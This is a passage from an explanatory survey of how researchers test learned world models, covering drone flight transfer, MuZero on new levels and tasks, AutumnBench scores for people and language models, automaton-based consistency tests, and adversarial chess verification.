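The new test is quick and works for any model that predicts rewards. It is also a less severe test of the model than training a policy inside it, because a choice among five sequences offers few chances to pick one whose predicted reward is far too high. The policies in Lu and colleagues' ball experiment, by contrast, took 19.2 million steps inside models trained on 100,000 real steps. Reka acknowledges that the test does not capture how an agent would behave over a long period of reacting to events.

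### A drone in an unfamiliar corridor

A good score in the training environment can mislead in the same way when the environment changes instead of the policy. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) trained four DreamerV3-style world models, each with its own policy, to fly a drone past five upright panels using a depth camera. The training runs differed in how the simulator placed the panels. They then used the trained models and policies to fly a real drone without further training.

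| Panel layouts in training | Simulation: layouts as in training | Simulation: ten panels | Real corridor with five panels | Real L-shaped corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 54.5% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Random, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Random, independent | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

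The agent with the highest score on its own training layouts failed every flight in the L-shaped corridor, which contained industrial objects instead of panels. It got through the corridor that resembled its training room, so real flight itself was not the problem. In simulation, it did much worse when the panels moved, so it was not the best agent overall. Three flights per corridor are too few to compare the agents closely.

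The model and the policy changed together in this experiment, so either could have caused the failure. Before training the policies, Zanatta and colleagues measured the models' prediction errors on layouts with independently placed panels. The error was 3.07 for the model trained on one layout and 1.47 for the model trained on random layouts of this kind. But the model trained on five layouts had a higher error, 3.56, and its policy still flew through the L-shaped corridor without trouble. The model that predicted best across the simulated layouts did not have the most successful policy either.

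Zanatta and colleagues also ran a test much like Reka's original, except that each policy had trained with its own model. After 2.5 seconds of normal flight, they cut off the sensors and the policy steered by the model's predictions. In a corridor similar to the training room, all four models brought the drone close to a target 12 metres away without a collision. In a longer corridor, the drone alternated between 2.5 seconds with sensors and 5 seconds without, and covered 76% of a 24.7-metre flight on predictions alone. The error in the predicted depth images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second without sensors to 0.048 after five seconds, and the predictions improved again each time the sensors came back.

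## Tests that score what the agent can do with its model

The drone's flights without sensors tested each model by how well a policy could steer using that model's predictions. Some researchers score only the agent's behaviour. They put an agent in a new level, give it a new task or ask it a question about its environment, and count how often it succeeds.

One reason to score what agents do is that people and agents of every type can attempt the same task, whereas prediction errors are hard to compare across types of model, and a computer can't read a person's predictions directly. Scoring behaviour also weights errors by their consequences, so getting the shade of a wall wrong matters less than getting the location of a mug wrong.

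The drawback is that success depends on more than the model. Suppose two robots have to fetch a mug from a closed cupboard. The one with an accurate model fails because its planner looks only three steps ahead, while the one with a poor model finds the mug because it habitually pulls every handle. Exploration also affects the score, because it determines what data the model learns from. A behavioural score is therefore evidence about the whole agent, and to learn about the model, researchers need to compare agents that differ in little else.

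### MuZero in new levels and on new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons with MuZero. They used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games in which a program generates the maps, terrain and backgrounds. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played levels they had never seen. This is a grade 4 test because the layout and appearance are new but the basic rules stay the same.

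Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which learns values without a model, built on the same code and network. An intermediate version also learned to predict five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but did not use the predictions to choose actions. They also added training losses to MuZero that made its model retain more information about the observations.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
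|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to pick out true future frames from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future latent states | 0.64 |

Scores on this scale range from 0 to 1. MuZero scores 0.14 higher than Q-learning, but the Q-learning agent made up 0.09 of that when it learned a model, without any planning. Learning to predict seems to give the network better features for judging a situation. Much of the benefit of a model may therefore not depend on correct predictions in the new levels.

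The bottom three rows support Young and colleagues' doubts about training a model only on rewards, values and policies. Decoded images from Chaser, one of the games, suggest why. Plain MuZero kept precise information about the character's position only for the current step, while the version that also learned to reconstruct images could predict the position several steps ahead.

The additional losses were useful only when the training data was varied. They barely improved the score on new levels when agents trained on ten levels, but improved it a lot when agents trained on 100 or more. Even among agents that did equally well in training, those with the additional losses generally did better on new levels.

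Anand and colleagues then tested agents on new tasks instead of new levels. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The agents trained from images on 10 or 45 tasks and then faced tasks with new reward functions.

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero that also reconstructs images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 training tasks:** on those tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
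| On new tasks, without practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| On new tasks, after 10 million steps of practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| **45 training tasks:** on those tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| On new tasks, without practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| On new tasks, after 10 million steps of practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero beat Q-learning on new tasks without practice, but it still failed most of the time, and reconstructing images made little difference. Anand and colleagues suggest that the training data came from behaviour suited to the old tasks, so the model may have been inaccurate elsewhere. They also suggest that, because the model learned from rewards, it may have represented mainly features that mattered only for those tasks.

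Another explanation they suggest is that the agent has to find out what the new task rewards, which is a separate problem from predicting well. A robot may predict perfectly how a drawer will move without knowing that its task is now to close the drawer. Two earlier agents designed to adapt quickly, which could practise a little on each new task, reached 32% to 40%. That is consistent with this explanation, though these agents had also trained for eight times as many steps and received the simulator's state instead of images.

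### A world model that reads the game's manual

An agent can learn what a new task rewards by reading about it. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* tests this with a courier on a 10 × 10 grid. In most of the games, the courier shares the grid with three other figures, one that has a message, one that should receive it, and one that is an enemy. A manual describes each figure in a sentence, such as "The ferry chasing you is an enemy".

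The model, LED-WM, is a version of DreamerV3 that matches each sentence to a figure by the figure's symbol and how it has moved relative to the courier. The policy trains on experience simulated by the model and does not plan during play.

In every game of one training set, one figure chased the courier, one fled and one stayed still. LED-WM won 96.6% of unseen games with this combination of movements, even though the wording and the figures' roles were new. When the movements also formed new combinations, such as three chasers, it won only 51.6%. This is a grade 3 test, because the model had seen each kind of movement before.

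Two agents without a world model did better on the new combinations. One, designed to ignore chance links between a figure and its role, won 76% of games. The other, which had first practised on easier games, won 95%. Little in LED-WM's training games required it to learn that figures move independently of one another. In a related set of games whose training data contained several combinations, LED-WM did better than an earlier world model that relied on expert demonstrations.

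The researchers also tried to test the model more directly. For each unseen game, the model generated 60 trajectories from the manual and the starting position. If these suggested that the policy would do badly, the researchers trained it further on imagined trajectories of that game. An improvement in the real game would suggest that the imagined trajectories contained correct information about it.

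The improvements were tiny. On games with the familiar movements, the average score rose from 1.4478 to 1.4513. It could hardly have risen further, because an agent that won every game in the easiest set scored 1.5. On harder games with five figures, the score rose from −0.11 to −0.01, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers report no such result for the new movement combinations, which were the hardest test of the model and left the most room to improve the policy.

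### Twenty-four ways to explore without a task

The earlier curiosity experiments gave conflicting results about which intrinsic reward produces the best model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in one Dreamer framework and scored each model by how well an agent could use it, not by its prediction error.

They divide the rewards into three families:

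- **Curiosity** (nine rewards) pays for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress.
- **Entropy** (four rewards) pays for visiting states that are rare in the agent's past experience.
- **Competency** (eleven rewards) pays for control over outcomes, for example for learning skills that a classifier can tell apart by their results.

During exploration, the agent follows only its intrinsic reward. The environment also supplies task rewards, which train a separate reward predictor but do not affect the world model or the exploration. A task policy then trains in imagination on the predicted rewards. Keller and colleagues call the policy's first test zero-shot because the agent has never collected data while pursuing the task. They use the term more loosely than Meta-World does, because the reward predictor has already learned from the task's rewards.

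On 25 simulated control tasks, the agents received information about their own joints (proprioception). After a million steps of exploration, many of the 24 rewards led to the same performance as training on the task itself. The agents also played Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, which they saw as images. There, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score after five million steps, and many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration.

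Images alone don't explain the difference, because the agents also did well on walking tasks from images. Keller and colleagues point to the way achievements in Craftax build on one another. A stone pickaxe, for example, requires several earlier steps. An explorer that never completes those steps collects no data on what the pickaxe can do. We can't tell from the score whether an agent failed because it lacked such data or because its model learned poorly from the data it had.

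To test whether one model could serve several tasks, Keller and colleagues had a simulated two-legged walker explore the environment of a standing task. They then used the model to train policies for standing, walking and running. The best models worked about as well for these tasks as training on each task directly. All three tasks use the same body and physics, so this is a grade 2 test, in which a new goal leads the agent to different states.

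Results in a robot kitchen were more uneven. The agent opened the microwave every time when its model came from exploration with the novelty reward RND. None of the 24 rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a burner, in 20% of attempts.

In the last test, the agents could practise. Keller and colleagues kept each world model and its replay buffer but replaced the task policy and reward predictor with untrained ones, so that no agent benefited from a policy already trained on the task. They trained the new policy briefly in the fixed model, then trained both model and policy on 500,000 steps of Craftax. The best agent scored 15.8, and an agent that started from nothing scored 5.9. An agent without the earlier exploration needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well as the best agent.

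That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. Exploring first took more steps in total for a single task, and would save steps only if the agent reused the model for other tasks. Part of the gain may also have come from the replay buffer, because the model could keep training on the old data.

The 15.8 came from Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. No reward was best everywhere. On average over nine adaptation tests, Never Give Up improved on starting from scratch by 23.8% of the task-trained score, RND by 20.1% and disagreement by 19.8%. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, improved on it by 25.8%, although curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall.

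### When more practice in imagination hurts

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained in imagination before it practised in the real environment. They compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates, averaging over the seven best intrinsic rewards.

More imagined training helped the image-based walker both at the start and after real practice. In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's initial score but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. Increasing the number to 500,000 did not improve the initial score further and made later learning much worse.

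Their explanation is that the model predicts familiar situations well but not the steps that would lead further into the game. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model sticks to what the model already covers. It may, for example, become very good at gathering wood and rarely try anything else. Long training could also make a policy less flexible regardless of the model's errors.

The result for 500,000 updates is harder to interpret, because those policies had trained alongside the model during exploration, while the others were trained from scratch in the finished model. That difference doesn't affect the comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates.

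This experiment shows that a behavioural score can be a misleading measure of a model. Each set of policies started from the same world models, so the differences in score came from the policies. A test of initial performance would favour 50,000 updates, while a test after real practice would favour 5,000.

### Asking questions about the whole environment

A task reward covers only the parts of an environment that matter for that task. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore propose WorldTest, a test that uses several kinds of questions about the environment. An environment-level query is a question whose answer depends on the environment's rules as a whole, such as whether a robot could ever get a full mug onto the top shelf. A recording of the robot failing doesn't settle the question, because another sequence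 of actions might work.

WorldTest turns each question into something the agent has to do:

1. The researchers tell the agent what type of question to expect, but not the question itself.
2. The agent explores the environment without any reward. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The researchers derive a new environment from the original one and give the agent an objective in it.
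4. The agent acts in the new environment, and only its actions count towards the score.

The original environment M and a question ξ determine a new environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The procedure does not depend on how the agent represents what it has learned, so people can take the same test.

AutumnBench applies the method to 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games or puzzles, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, chance affects what happens. An agent can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, or do nothing for a step, which Warrier and colleagues call a no-op. Each world comes with three tasks, or 129 in total:

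- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent steps through a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end. It then chooses from six options for the hidden part of the last frame.
- **Change detection.** The agent acts in a version of the world where one rule changes at some point. It has to report the step at which the change appeared.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset.

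These tasks differ in what is new to the agent. In planning, only the goal is new and the rules stay the same, so an agent that explored well may already have seen every step it needs. Change detection introduces a new rule, as in grade 4, but the agent only has to know the old rules well enough to notice that something no longer fits them. It doesn't have to predict the new rule's effects.

### One task from exploration to answer

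Warrier and colleagues published the notes that Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model, kept during a masked-frame task. The world is a black 16 × 16 grid with one blue cell, which moves by itself, partly at random.

The blue cell moved left when Claude pressed "right" and right when it pressed "left", so Claude wrote in its notes that the keys work in reverse. It extended this rule when the cell also moved left after "up" and "down". At the left edge, the cell went back and forth whichever key Claude pressed, and Claude noted that the cell was trapped there. Clicks had no visible effect. Claude did not try a no-op, which would have shown that the cell moves without a key press.

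The test recording began with a series of no-ops, but the blue cell moved anyway. Claude immediately noted that this differed from what it had seen during exploration. It then proposed one regular pattern after another, first gravity, then an oscillation, then a steady climb, without ever mentioning chance.

An 8 × 8 region was hidden from frame 10 onward. The recording showed three clicks inside the region, and several blue cells later came out of it. Claude picked the option whose blue cells best matched where the clicks were. But the cells had been moving for many steps since the clicks, so those locations were a poor guide.

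Warrier and colleagues see two weaknesses here and in other runs. The models tend to overlook no-ops and resets as ways to gain information. They also often keep relying on the rules they inferred during exploration, even after noticing that the test contradicts them.

### How people and language models scored

The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five language models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The table shows average scores, with a random agent for comparison.

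| Agent | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | Not scored | 39.9% | Not scored |

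The overall human score of 90.2% is meant to represent an engaged participant, not an average one. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores, so a pass-or-fail problem counts as solved if about five of the 20 solve it. Each language model had a single attempt, which is more like picking one participant at random. The human lead is therefore smaller than it looks, though the table doesn't show by how much.

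The random agent, which pressed keys and clicked at random for up to 1,000 steps, reached 39.9% of the goals, more than any of the five models of 2025. The language models probably took far fewer steps, so their lower scores don't mean that they understood nothing about the worlds. The random agent never reached 13 of the goals but always reached nine others, so success on one of those nine is hardly evidence of a world model.

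Change detection has a similar problem. Reporting the change at the right step, or one step before it, scores 1, and any earlier report scores 0. If t is the reported step, t* is the true one and x = t/t*, a late report scores

1.377/(1 − xe⁻ˣ) − 1.178

If the change happens at step 20, reporting step 40 scores 0.71. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the report. On average, the random agent triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases. If it then always reported the last step, it would score at least 16% without any knowledge of the rules. Three of the five 2025 models scored lower.

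### Exploration, and the limits of a perfect model

The published data on exploration help explain the human lead. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people often repeated much of their previous sequence of actions. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence, the overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one small change is a good way to isolate its effect. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that resets caused the higher scores.

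People also used more no-ops, but the set-up partly explains this. For people, the world ran at three to eight frames per second, and a no-op happened automatically whenever they did nothing. A person who paused to look at the blue cell would have seen it move. For the language models, the world stood still until they chose an action, so a no-op happened only if they chose one.

Because each world is a short program, the researchers could measure how much of it was covered during exploration by counting the conditional rules that were triggered. People triggered 92.5% of the rules, and the 2025 models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. But Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules and scored only 25.6%, so experiencing a rule was often not enough for a model to use it.

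Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had the true program for every world. It still scored below the human level on all three types of task. When planning, it searched only ten actions ahead. In worlds with randomness, it may mistake chance for a change in the rules because its method of comparing simulations is simple. An agent with a perfect model can therefore do poorly on AutumnBench if it plans badly or reasons badly about uncertainty.

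Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, well above o3's 27.5%, but no model scored anything on 12 of the 43 worlds. Other tests examine how newer models learn from experience. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studies recordings of two of these models playing unfamiliar games that leave out the cultural knowledge a model would usually rely on. In a test by Epoch AI, a research group, newer models had difficulty learning from their own play, as the models of 2025 had. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. They had the rulebook and could take notes, but they did not improve with repetition and stayed far below an expert's score.

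### What carries over to reinforcement-learning agents

None of these language models trained in AutumnBench's worlds. They read the grid as text, kept notes, and drew on a great deal of knowledge from earlier training. A Dreamer-type agent would instead adjust the weights of its model over many thousands of steps. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent would predict new situations, and the habit of ignoring no-ops may be specific to language models.

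The test itself can still be used on reinforcement-learning agents, because exploration has no time limit and an agent could train a world model from scratch during that phase. Warrier and colleagues describe how the agent could then answer each type of question. To fill in a masked frame, it uses the model to generate many rollouts with the recorded actions, discards those that contradict the visible cells, and picks the option that occurs most often in the rest. To plan, it searches a tree of predicted outcomes.

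For change detection, the agent reports the first observation xₜ that is much more surprising than the model expected:

−log p̂(xₜ | history) > κH

Here p̂ is the probability the model assigned to the observation, H is the entropy of its prediction, and κ is a preset threshold. Separating expected from unexpected surprise keeps the agent from raising an alarm at every random event.

This rule would also expose gaps in the agent's experience. Suppose a kitchen robot never opened the fridge while exploring, and its model confidently predicts that the door will not move. If the door opens during the test, the robot will report that the rules have changed, because it cannot tell a new rule from an old one it never learned.

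## Telling learned rules from memorised regularities

A wrong prediction may only mean that the agent lacked the relevant experience. A right prediction is ambiguous too, because a model can reach it in more than one way. Suppose the kitchen model correctly predicts the mug's position at every step of a hundred new trips from the shelf to the sink and on to the table. Any of these models could do that:

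- **Stored cases.** The model finds the recorded moment most like the present one and repeats what came next.
- **A shortcut.** The model relies on a regularity that holds in the data but not in the environment. The robot has never left the sink without the mug, so "after the sink, the mug moves with the robot" has always been true.
- **The environment's rules.** The mug moves with the robot while the gripper holds it.

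The new trips come from the same policy, so all three models get a perfect score. Their predictions differ when the robot leaves the sink with an empty gripper. The rule predicts that the mug stays at the sink, while the shortcut and the stored cases both predict that it moves. If the robot instead carries the mug from the sink to the fridge, a route it has only walked empty-handed, the shortcut predicts the mug's path correctly, but the stored cases still predict its usual path along the north wall.

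A network may combine all three, for example by using rules for the robot's own steps and stored cases for the cook. A well-chosen test can rule out a particular shortcut or table, but no finite set of tests can prove that a model has learned the rules, because a large enough table of cases would pass them all.

### How easy test data inflate a score

If researchers assign one transition in ten to the test set at random, there is a 99% chance that the step just before or just after a given test transition is in the training set. The robot moves at most one tile per step, so a model can score well by interpolating between neighbours. Holding out whole trips prevents this, but a held-out trip may still be nearly identical to one of the thousand in the training set.

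Static backgrounds inflate image scores in a similar way. If only a 4 × 4 pixel mug moves in a 64 × 64 image, at most 32 of the 4,096 pixels change (the 16 it leaves and the 16 it enters), so repeating the last frame gets at least 99.2% of the pixels right.

A raw score therefore means little without the scores of methods that cannot have learned the rules:

- **Last frame repeated.** This method predicts that nothing will change.
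- **Nearest stored trajectory.** This method searches the training data for the most similar history and actions, and copies what followed. Robotics researchers have long used such baselines. *Multiple Interactions Made Easy (MIME)* (2018), for example, describes one that retrieves the 11 robot trajectories that best match a video of a person doing a task.
- **Action ignored.** Researchers train the same network without giving it the actions. The action-sensitivity test and the action-shuffle ratio look for the same weakness in a finished model.

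A simple score for the comparison is 1 − E/E₀, where E is the model's error and E₀ is the baseline's. The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that only matches the baseline.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) measures how much the predictors in video models improve their accuracy. In each of 27,000 trials, a model had to pick the true continuation of a first-person household video clip from 11 candidates taken from the same video. Maheshwari compared each model with a copy whose predictor was switched off, so the copy could only pick the candidate most like the recent past. Switching on the predictor raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for V-JEPA 2.1, a joint-embedding model, but by only 3 to 4 points for its predecessor, V-JEPA 2.

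Accurate images don't guarantee that a model has kept information about actions. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) compares five models with nearly equal image accuracy (19.96 to 20.63 dB). The share of variance in the actions that could be recovered from the models' latent states ranged from 0.16 to 0.84.

### Different histories, same state

Baselines can show that a test is too easy, but not what a model has learned. That is easier to determine in a domain whose rules are fully known. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies sequence models, which predict the next symbol in a string, in domains that form a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, and in each state a symbol either leads to one particular next state or is not allowed.

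In a five-cell corridor, for example, an agent starts in cell 1 and can move right (R) or left (L), but not into a wall. Both moves are allowed in cells 2, 3 and 4, so checking which next moves a model allows can't reveal whether it distinguishes these cells. Longer sequences can, because LL is allowed from cell 3 but runs into the wall from cell 2. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that any two states of an automaton without redundant states can be distinguished by a sequence that is allowed from one but not the other.

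Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from the theorem:

- **Compression.** After two histories that lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations. R and RRL both lead to cell 2. A model that counts only the R's would place the agent in cell 3 after RRL and wrongly allow LL.
- **Distinction.** After two histories that lead to different states, a model should allow different continuations, and the right ones. R leads to cell 2 and RR to cell 3. A model that always allows every move would accept LL after both.

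The model that allows every move passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, so researchers need both tests. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, it would also correctly predict the allowed next moves in 998 cells.

Sequence models give every symbol some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%. Among pairs of histories that lead to the same state, the compression score is the average share that the model treats alike. For two histories that lead to different states, distinction recall is the share of the true distinguishing sequences that the model allows after one history and rejects after the other.

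In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination, and none of the test pairs appeared in the training data. The models scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs.

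Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, though the destination remained reachable. The last four columns show the share of routes that stayed valid for different chances of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
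| Shortest, with street lengths randomly altered | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The models trained on efficient routes broke down after small disturbances, much like a world model trained only on expert demonstrations. The random-walk model did far better, but the variety of its routes may not be the only reason. It had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 91 million routes, while the shortest-route model had 89 million parameters and trained on 2.9 million routes. The model in the middle row also had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 31 million routes, so parameter count alone can't explain the random-walk model's advantage.

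Even the random-walk model's errors were more than random mistakes. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above others. A map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

Results were similar for the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while one trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down immediately after detours. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually judged further statements differently.

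*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns at once improved its score on the compression test for the taxi routes but slightly lowered its score on the distinction test.

### From automata to a kitchen with a cook in it

To apply these tests to a reinforcement-learning agent, researchers need the true states, which a simulator can provide. Most environments accept any action at any time, so researchers would compare which observations the model predicts instead of which moves are allowed. If the environment is random, they have to compare probabilities, for example by sampling many rollouts after each history.

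When part of the state is hidden from the robot, a fair compression test needs histories that lead to the same state and also give the robot the same information about it. Suppose two histories end in the same state, with the milk in the fridge, but the robot saw the cook put it there in only one of them. A good model should then make different predictions for the two histories.

In a continuous space, two histories almost never lead to exactly the same state, so the test needs a measure of similarity. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, provides one for finite environments that are random and partly hidden:

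d(h, h′) = max over π of W₁(P^π(future | h), P^π(future | h′))

Here π ranges over a chosen family of controllers with limited memory and a fixed horizon. P^π(future | h) is the distribution of observations that follow history h when π acts. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two futures differ only in the mug's position, by one tile, W₁ is small, whereas a measure based on exact matches would treat them as completely different. Histories at distance zero count as the same state for these controllers.

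Nixon's exact results cover small problems, such as a grid world and a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. For a robot, researchers would first have to divide the continuous joint angles into bins, and they could check only a sample of the controllers.

### What a model learns from a little new data

A physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new question after very few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test sequence models. Its inductive-bias probe trains copies of a model on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state. The probe then checks whether each copy gives the same answer for new histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for those that lead to different states.

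One test gave each cell in a five-cell corridor a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the model on a few labelled histories. If the model represents the current cell, the copy should give the same label to all histories that end in the same cell. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored only 0.48, even though it always preferred a legal next move. An LSTM scored 0.78.

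For their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. High values are easy to reach on this task. A planet on a circular one-year orbit moves about 7 degrees a week, so predicting that it won't move gives a weekly R² of about 0.986, though the transformer did much better than that.

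The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different, meaningless formula, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), for each of five samples of solar systems. The program did recover the correct law from a comparison model that received the true state.

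The test was demanding in one respect, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so is hard to infer from the positions. But some of the formulas didn't even include distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the input during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the model received. They then used linear probes to find out what the model encoded.

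| Past positions | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history of positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. With only two positions, it needs something like Newton's method, because the next position is approximately 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt², where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Models with longer histories predicted more accurately, so choosing a model by prediction error would have favoured the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would work better in truly unfamiliar situations, but this remains a conjecture.

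The inductive-bias probe needs a simulator's true states to label the small datasets. Exact matches are too strict in a continuous space, so Vafa and colleagues measure how well a copy's answer for one history predicts its answer for another, and compare the result with that of a model given the true state. In a random or partly hidden environment, the labels should depend only on what the history reveals. Unlike the frozen-model tests, which measure how accurately an unchanged model predicts, the probe measures how a model learns a new task.

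### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A model can score well on average and still make rare but serious errors. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such errors in chess. They trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. On held-out games, the models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

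In the test, an opponent plays white and makes only legal moves. Each turn, it plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The opponent wins if the model makes an illegal move. At least one model from every collection lost some games this way, and none of the 24 was fully reliable. Against most models, the opponent won nearly every game.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much less likely to make illegal moves until Balogh and Jelasity changed the opening. The table shows how often it made them.

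| Opening | Opponent plays random legal moves | Opponent searches for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity explain that a model trained on good games tends to steer play back to familiar positions, where its errors don't show. Some models became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. The rules of chess don't depend on the number of moves, so these models must have relied on something other than the rules.

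The experiments also cast doubt on probes. A linear probe could recover the board from a model's internal state, but the model's moves seemed to depend little on that information. With the larger training sets, most of the illegal moves in one test were also illegal on the board the probe recovered, so the model made them even though the correct information was present in its internal state.

This method needs only a way to check whether a prediction is allowed, not an automaton or a probability threshold. For a world model, the opponent would be a search for actions that maximise the difference between the prediction and the simulator's result. In a continuous environment, researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as a mistake. In a random environment, a single mismatch doesn't show that the model is wrong, so they should count as mistakes only predicted outcomes that the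 simulator almost never produces, or compare whole distributions. The search picks the worst cases, so its result is not an error rate. It is still relevant to planning, because planners also tend to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

### When a video model copies the nearest case

A controlled experiment with video generators provides more direct evidence of copying. Researchers trained diffusion models on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, fell or collided. The models received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. For constant motion within the training range, the best model's average speed error was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither 100 times more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

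When the models made errors, they tended to copy similar cases from their training data. One model trained on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When the first frames showed a ball at a speed between these ranges, the model tended to make it slow or fast. Adding examples from the middle of the gap largely corrected this, even though the total amount of data stayed the same. Another model trained only on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square right after the given frames, and it made this kind of substitution in all 1,400 tests. Colour most strongly influenced which cases the models copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

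The same study found better results for new combinations. Each video contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. Human judges rated generated videos of combinations missing from training. They found 67% physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose from 0.6 million to 6 million, so variety may not account for all the improvement.

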